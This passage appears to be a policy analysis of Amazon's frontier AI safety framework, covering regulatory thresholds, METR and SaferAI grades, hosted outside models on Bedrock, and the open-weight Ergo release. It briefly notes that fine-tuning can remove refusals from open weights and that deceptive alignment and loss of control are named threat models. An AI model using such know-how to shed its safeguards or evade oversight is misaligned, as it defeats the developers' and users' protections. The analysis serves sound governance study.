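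Amazon announced the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that 55 billion of Ergo's parameters are active for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo would cross the EU's threshold after roughly 30 trillion tokens and California's after roughly 300 trillion. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Ergo could plausibly fall under the EU presumption, but reaching California's threshold would take far more data or a great deal of further training.

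It is harder to tell how the Act applies to the Nova models. Nova Premier came out in April 2025, before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply that August, so Amazon has until August 2027 to make it comply, even if it passes the threshold. Nova 2.0 Lite has no such grace period. Krishna and colleagues call it one of the most capable reasoning models in the Nova 2.0 series, but that doesn't show how much computing was used to train it.

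If one of Amazon's models poses systemic risk under the Act, Amazon must assess it for loss of control and harmful manipulation, even if its public framework doesn't cover them. It would also have to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. Amazon could have done this without the public knowing. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 alongside its main policy.

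### METR's comparison and SaferAI's grades

METR records which of nine common elements each of the twelve published frameworks contains, without scoring them. Amazon's has eight, lacking only a set of conditions for halting development, which eight of the other eleven companies have. METR also identifies the three threat models that appear most often: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Amazon's list consists of these three, with the first widened to all CBRN weapons. It omits the dangers that METR found in only some of the policies: autonomous replication, advanced persuasion and deceptive alignment. METR is not a detached observer of Amazon, because it commented on a draft of the framework and reviewed the company's test results.

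Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, did the most detailed grading. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Amazon scored 18 per cent overall, which was the median and tied it with Microsoft for sixth place.

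| Criterion | Amazon | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| **Risk identification** | 11% | 32% |
| Covering the known risks | 25% | 75% |
| Justifying the risks left out | 0% | 50% |
| Looking for unknown risks | 10% | 10% |
| Modelling how harm would come about | 11% | 41% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 16% | 28% |
| **Risk treatment** | 23% | 41% |
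| Containment, such as security for model weights | 74% | 74% |
| Assurance that a model will not itself cause harm | 10% | 30% |
| Monitoring against the thresholds | 8% | 51% |
| **Risk governance** | 21% | 49% |

Amazon's lowest score was on risk identification, the part of the review that bears most directly on its list, and only three companies scored lower there. To do well on covering known risks, a framework had to include cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. Frameworks earned more credit for breaking loss of control into parts and for citing the literature behind their choice of risks, but Amazon did neither. Anthropic scored 50 per cent with much the same three subjects as Amazon.

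Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Magic and Naver all scored zero for justifying exclusions. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, explained that it left out radiological and nuclear risks because it judged the research on them immature and lacking clear threat models. Stelling and colleagues still gave it only 10 per cent, since their criterion requires evidence such as published threat models or review by named experts. Amazon kept all four kinds of weapon without giving a reason, and later found in its own trial that a model helped non-experts most with radiological weapons.

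Amazon scored 10 per cent for seeking unknown risks, the highest score in the group. Its framework describes red-teamers as a source of early insight into emerging capabilities, which Stelling and colleagues counted as a hint that testing might reveal new dangers. No company committed to a process for finding new risk domains.

The two reviews judge Amazon's testing schedule differently. METR credits Amazon with a schedule because it evaluates models during training, before release and before major updates. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon zero on frequency because they wanted tests repeated at set intervals of time and of growth in computing power. Under the schedule METR describes, Amazon would not have to retest an unchanged model even if outsiders found better ways to draw out its abilities.

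Amazon scored best on containment, probably in large part because its framework and appendix describe its security practices at length. The grades are based on written commitments, so a company with detailed documents can outscore one that does more but writes less. Stelling and colleagues ignored everything outside the frameworks, including evaluation reports, so Amazon got no credit for its weapons trial. The trial would presumably have raised its score for risk modelling, but not for justifying exclusions, because Amazon has published no such reasons anywhere else. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which came third.

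The Future of Life Institute's index, which grades companies on 37 indicators, does not include Amazon. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose nine developers using the Arena leaderboard of April 2026, evidence of continued investment in frontier models, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one company. Amazon's absence therefore reflects where its models stood that spring, not a judgment of its safety work. The index's section on safety frameworks is based on SaferAI's indicators, so a future grade for Amazon would rest on some of the same questions, though a separate panel of experts would answer them.

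### Amazon's account of how it identifies risks

Amazon's G7 report, which covers only the Nova models, answers a question about how the company identifies vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. Amazon says it combines automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and assessments with people, and repeats them as a model develops. These methods measure how close a model is to a threshold already on the list, but the answer doesn't explain how Amazon decides which dangers to list.

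In other answers, Amazon described how it could learn of new risks. It uses incident reports, including those that other organisations share, and takes part in international standards work, including with the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Asked about outside expertise, it repeated passages from the framework almost word for word, including the commitment to work with governments, experts and other companies on threat modelling. In February it had written that its thresholds should account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats", and in October it wrote "evolving and emerging threats". It gave no example of a threat that any of these partners had brought to its attention. Asked about assessing systemic risks with others, it answered in two sentences that it engages with universities, industry and government agencies and works with independent evaluators.

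Amazon filed the report before Stelling and colleagues published their grades, so it can't be a reply to them. No later public response from the company has been found.

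## Amazon as model developer and cloud provider, 2025 to December 2026

METR, SaferAI and the EU's Code of Practice all assess Amazon as a model developer, but its larger role in the industry has been as a host. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, writes that for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value in AI came from running data centres for companies such as Anthropic. When Amazon joined the White House commitments in July 2023, it claimed both roles, calling itself one of the world's leading "developers and deployers" of AI in *Our commitment to the responsible use of AI*. The February 2025 framework covers only its role as a developer.

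### Which models the framework covers

Amazon uses the phrase "developed by Amazon" three times in the framework: in the statement of purpose, in the central promise not to deploy a model over a threshold without safeguards, and in the rules on testing before launch. The framework refers to AWS throughout as the place where Amazon trains and stores its own models. It does not mention Bedrock or the outside models Amazon sells there.

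Amazon can therefore sell an outside model to the same customers, through the same service, without testing it against the three thresholds. It has offered a wider choice of outside models since the framework came out. OpenAI's models first reached AWS in August 2025, when Bedrock added two open-weight models, according to Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*. Herrera notes that AWS also offers models from Chinese developers.

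A customer may move between these models without noticing. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced a routing feature that estimates how hard a question is and sends easy ones to cheaper models to save money, as ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports. If an administrator lets the feature choose among several developers' models, one question could go to a model that Amazon has tested against its thresholds and the next to a model that only its developer has tested.

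### GPT-6 Cyber as an example

GPT-6 Cyber is an OpenAI model for security work, and eligible AWS customers can use it on Bedrock through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Red. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI promised eligible customers early access to a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, which it says has "unprecedented cybersecurity capabilities". Amazon wrote its cyber threshold for this kind of ability. It is not publicly known whether GPT-6 Cyber would cross that threshold, because no result of such a test has turned up, and Amazon never committed to running one on another company's model.

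The model falls under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because OpenAI developed it. The framework has tracked cybersecurity since its first version. OpenAI decides how dangerous the model is and what protections it needs.

OpenAI also provides the most visible safeguard, which is Daybreak's limit on who can use the model. That limit suits an ability that helps both defenders and attackers. AWS provides the servers, their security and optional tools such as Guardrails, which filters harmful content according to settings the customer chooses. In 2025 Amazon advertised Guardrails for use with OpenAI's open-weight models and claimed that it helps block up to 88 per cent of harmful content. Such a filter protects a business from embarrassing answers or misuse by its own users, but it does much less to stop a customer who wants harmful answers.

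AWS's contract with customers has two layers. The first, its general service terms, applies whichever model the customer uses. These terms make customers responsible for following the licence of any software they run, and prohibit content that breaks the law, infringes other people's rights or violates AWS's acceptable use policy. Under an earlier version of the terms, AWS begins enforcement by notifying the customer, and may ask them to remove the content or end access to it.

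The second layer depends on the model. AWS warns that outside models on Bedrock may carry extra terms or the seller's own licence agreement, according to *open weight ai model licenses*, a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers may use Claude only in line with Anthropic's usage policy and only in countries that Anthropic supports. A customer for GPT-6 Cyber would presumably accept comparable terms from OpenAI, on top of the Daybreak conditions.

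Amazon's framework does not require it to run its own tests on the OpenAI model or publish information about them at launch. It would require both if Amazon had built the model, even though the customers, servers and possible victims would be the same.

### Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon also owns part of two of the companies whose models it hosts. It announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, for a minority stake. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with part of the investment subject to conditions.

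Amazon committed its first $8 billion to Anthropic before publishing the framework in February 2025, so by then it had a close commercial partner with more than a year's experience of writing such policies. The OpenAI deal came a year later, too late to have influenced the original text.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it an opportunity to borrow from Anthropic, but the wording of its framework is closest to Magic's and to that of the 2024 national security memorandum. Amazon is not known to have held a stake in Magic, and the memorandum is a government document.

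Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI may also help explain why the framework covers only Amazon's own models. Amazon earns money when customers use Claude or GPT-6 on Bedrock, and its investments gain value if Anthropic or OpenAI does. It would lose money on both if it applied a threshold that kept one of their models off Bedrock. This gives Amazon a motive to keep the scope narrow, but doesn't prove that the motive affected its decision. Investors also have reason to want their companies' models to be safe, and a company with no stake in its suppliers might still leave safety decisions about their models to them. Amazon has not published a reason for the limit.

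### The security pages

Amazon's experience as a cloud provider shows most clearly in the framework's security appendix. Only the last of its sixteen items is devoted to AI systems. The others describe how Amazon protects everything it runs, from background checks on staff to the design of its processors. The table groups the main ones.

| Control | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
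| Encryption | Amazon stores model data and intermediate training results in encrypted form and manages the keys through a dedicated service | Someone who copies a disk or intercepts traffic |
| Hardware isolation | Separate chips, which Amazon calls the Nitro system, take over the job of dividing a server among users. Amazon says that no person can gain access to them | Other users of the same machine, and administrators who might look inside it |
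| Staff access | Employees need hardware security tokens and membership of a small permission group. Some sensitive operations need two people | Stolen passwords, and employees who try to take or alter a model |
| Supply chain checks | Amazon designs many parts itself, vets suppliers and ships assembled racks through central warehouses | Tampering before equipment reaches a data centre |
| Threat detection | Decoy servers attract attackers, and AWS staff look for abuse of the cloud | Intruders, and customers who use AWS to attack others |

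These controls matter for all three domains because someone who stole a dangerous model's weights could remove its safeguards and share it. Amazon calls the controls in the appendix a baseline for stronger ones still in development, so most were in place before any model came near a threshold. Amazon does not specify what it would add if a model did.

None of these controls stops a person with a valid account from asking a dangerous question, which is the main route to harm in the weapons domain. Encryption, for example, protects a conversation from eavesdroppers whatever its subject. Amazon therefore has to rely on its Safety Measures to address weapons risks.

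Cyber operations fit better. AWS's abuse teams could notice an attack launched from Amazon's own servers, whichever company's model helped plan it. They would be much less likely to notice an attack that a customer planned with a model on Bedrock and launched from elsewhere.

The appendix's controls protect least against the risks of automated AI research, because Amazon's own researchers are authorised users. Some of the controls might still help. Amazon requires two people to approve every code change, limits engineers to the systems their jobs require and monitors access for unusual patterns. These controls would also restrict an AI system doing research inside the company if Amazon treated it as a member of staff. Amazon does not say that it does, and it wrote these passages about human employees.

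Amazon's privacy promises to cloud customers can also make misuse harder to detect. Business Standard reports that Ergo runs on Bedrock with no access for Amazon's operators and with "zero data retention", so Amazon does not store prompts or answers. Amazon can still filter each request as it arrives, but without stored conversations its staff would find it hard to notice someone who spreads a weapons project over weeks of harmless-looking questions.

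### From Nova to Ergo, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026 Amazon was winding down most of the models it had written its framework for. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported on 30 July that the company had begun to retire Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon no longer treated them as a priority. Premier was the first model that Amazon publicly tested against its three thresholds, and it will presumably get few updates that would trigger new tests.

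Amazon moved resources to a new unit, Frontier Model Research, under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined from the start-up Covariant in 2024. The unit was to build a single competitive model in time for re:Invent. Constantin also recalls that Amazon had earlier closed its AGI Lab. Amazon lists its "AGI SF Lab" in the framework among the ways it advances safety research. If this is the same lab, the framework still listed it after it had closed, which is a small sign of how little Amazon had revised the text.

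In September Amazon joined a public argument over whether the industry should slow down. According to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), a spokesperson said companies should release only models that are safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," the spokesperson said. This position matches the framework, in which Amazon limits release but not development.

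Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued in a November essay quoted by the Hindustan Times that companies earn trust by engineering systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He compared a shutdown switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort that no driver depends on for everyday safety. He said that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a person's behalf, should have at most the permissions of the person operating it and often far fewer, and that developers should stress-test these controls and keep watching their models. According to the newspaper's summary, Garman also warned that "hype" about safety could distract leaders from building better software, and he appears to have counted a halt to new models among the distractions.

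Garman's approach controls a model's surroundings to limit what it can reach, whoever built it, whereas the framework assesses what a model can do and adds safeguards when it can do too much. His approach suits a company that runs other people's software, and it would cover the outside models that the framework leaves out. It also addresses loss of control, at least partly, because an agent that can't reach a payment system can't misuse one.

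At re:Invent, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which turns a customer's plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat. A company might use it to stop an agent from giving refunds above a set amount. Such permissions limit an agent's actions, but Amazon's weapons threshold concerns instruction. A model that explains how to make a pathogen exceeds no permission, because the dangerous action happens later, in a laboratory. Greenlight also depends on customers choosing to restrain their agents, so it would not stop a customer who wanted to use an agent for an attack.

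Amazon released the new unit's model, Ergo, on 1 December. It was the first open-weight model Amazon had developed itself. IBTimes Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* argues that a free model helps Amazon's other businesses by creating demand for AWS and showing off Amazon's Trainium chips, which Amazon plans to sell to outside customers from late 2027. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo also gives AWS an open-weight option that is not Chinese. Amazon's role as a cloud provider therefore helps to explain why it released its new flagship model with open weights, the form that leaves a developer with the least control.

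### Which safeguards survive on other people's machines

Anyone can download Ergo from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The smallest of its three versions needs at least four Nvidia GB300 processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, and the full version needs sixteen. Few hobbyists own this equipment, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent it. Standard free software for running models supported Ergo from the day it was released.

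The safeguards in Amazon's framework differ in how much they depend on Amazon running the model.

| Safeguard in the framework | When someone else hosts Ergo unchanged | When someone modifies Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Still works | New training can supply what Amazon removed |
| Alignment training, including refusals | Still works | Further training can weaken or remove it |
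| Training that resists malicious fine-tuning | Not yet needed | Becomes the main defence, of unknown strength |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Gone, unless the host adds its own | Gone, unless the host adds its own |
| Response to reported incidents | Amazon can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone install it | Same |
| Security for the weights | No longer relevant | No longer relevant |

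Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is the simplest way to change a model's behaviour. When Amazon first described training that resists malicious fine-tuning, customers could reach its models only through AWS, where Amazon could refuse suspicious jobs. But people can fine-tune Ergo on their own equipment as often as they like without Amazon knowing. Amazon still has some chance of noticing abuse when customers fine-tune or host Ergo on SageMaker AI, an AWS service.

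Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot get them back. Amazon's promise to test a model again before any major update covers only its own updates, not a version that someone else has trained to be better at hacking. The framework's largest section, on security, barely applies to a model that anyone may download, although it still protects Amazon's unreleased models.

That leaves the licence, which lets people run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including for profit, subject to an acceptable use policy. A company that sells access to AI models and whose group earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, which would let Amazon ask large hosts for filters or monitoring. IBTimes Australia presents the clause as a commercial limit, and no evidence has turned up that Amazon uses it for safety. Amazon could sue a business that breaks the licence, but the licence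 is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a crime.

The framework makes open weights harder to justify, though it does not forbid them. Amazon promises to hold back a model that exceeds a threshold if its safeguards are inadequate, and filters that an attacker can leave out would not be adequate. To release Ergo within its own rules, Amazon would need to show either that the model was below all three thresholds without filters, or that its training could withstand determined attempts to undo it.

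Amazon responded to the radiological finding for Nova 2.0 Lite partly by strengthening its filters and monitoring. If Ergo gave similar help, any extra training would still apply to copies of the weights run outside Bedrock, but Bedrock's filters and monitoring would not.

### Test results for Ergo

Amazon has promised to publish evaluation information for each frontier launch. In its announcement, Amazon called Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so by its own description the promise applies to Ergo.

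The announcement gives many figures for usefulness, speed and cost, but no results for weapons, cyber operations or automated AI research have turned up in it or in press coverage of the launch. Their absence alone would not break the promise, because Amazon said it would use model documentation to report such results. It is still unclear whether Amazon put them in Ergo's model card or any technical report. A report like Krishna and colleagues' on Nova 2.0 Lite would show readers how Amazon had dealt with the missing filters.

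In published results from Amazon's internal test of very long software tasks, Ergo succeeded 20.5 per cent of the time, against 60.1 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On FrontierML, a public benchmark that Amazon groups under science and machine learning, Ergo scored 24.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. These scores are a rough guide, but a model that fails most such tasks is unlikely to replace a whole staff of AI researchers, as Amazon's third threshold requires.

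Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of Amazon's internal software engineering tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Skill at writing and repairing code can help with finding flaws in it, so this result is a reason to run cyber tests, but it can't replace them. Software benchmarks also don't measure whether a model could help someone make weapons. Amazon designed Ergo for programmers, but a general language model learns chemistry and biology from its training text unless someone removes that material.

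Any verdict on weapons or cyber operations would also depend on which existing tools Amazon uses as the baseline, and it has not settled this. When Ergo came out, people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scores 46.6 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 38 for Ergo. If Kimi counts as a public tool, Ergo may add little to what an attacker could already do, and Amazon could release it with few safeguards. If only search engines and published research count, Ergo could cross the threshold. Ergo is now public too, so if public models count, it raises the baseline that Amazon's next model must exceed to be considered dangerous.

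### Two readings of the scope

Amazon's decision to cover only its own models can be defended as a sensible division of responsibility. A developer has the training data and early versions of its model, can test it without filters and can retrain it if problems appear. A host usually receives a finished product. The EU's Code and California's law both put their main duties on developers. If every cloud company applied its own thresholds, one might accept an OpenAI model that another banned, for reasons unrelated to the model's risk. Amazon would also have a conflict of interest in judging other companies' models, because it competes with those companies as a developer and profits from them as a host and shareholder.

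This defence works well for GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI has a framework with a cyber category, keeps the weights and decides who gets access. A second test by Amazon might catch a mistake, but OpenAI clearly has primary responsibility.

The same defence is weaker for other models on Bedrock because it assumes that the developer has its own policy. AWS sells Chinese models, but none of the twelve company frameworks that METR had compared by December 2025 came from a Chinese developer. Amazon may be the only company involved in supplying these models that has published thresholds for severe harm, and it does not apply those thresholds to them. On this reading, the framework leaves a gap at one of the main places where customers get powerful models.

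The gap is wider for open-weight models. When a customer runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock, OpenAI can't block a prompt or close the account, because it has already released the weights. AWS can do both, and it knows who the customer is and controls the servers, so it is better placed than the developer to prevent misuse. A host could do some of this without repeating every developer's tests. For instance, it could check whether a model has published test results on weapons and cyber operations, and require filters for models that don't. Amazon's service terms allow it to act against an abusive customer, but its framework does not set out when a hosted model is dangerous enough to need such measures.

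Other companies will now host Ergo, a model that Amazon developed, on servers that Amazon doesn't control. The framework's scope implies that hosts have no duty to assess the models they run. If so, Amazon has to make sure that Ergo is safe even where the host adds no protection.
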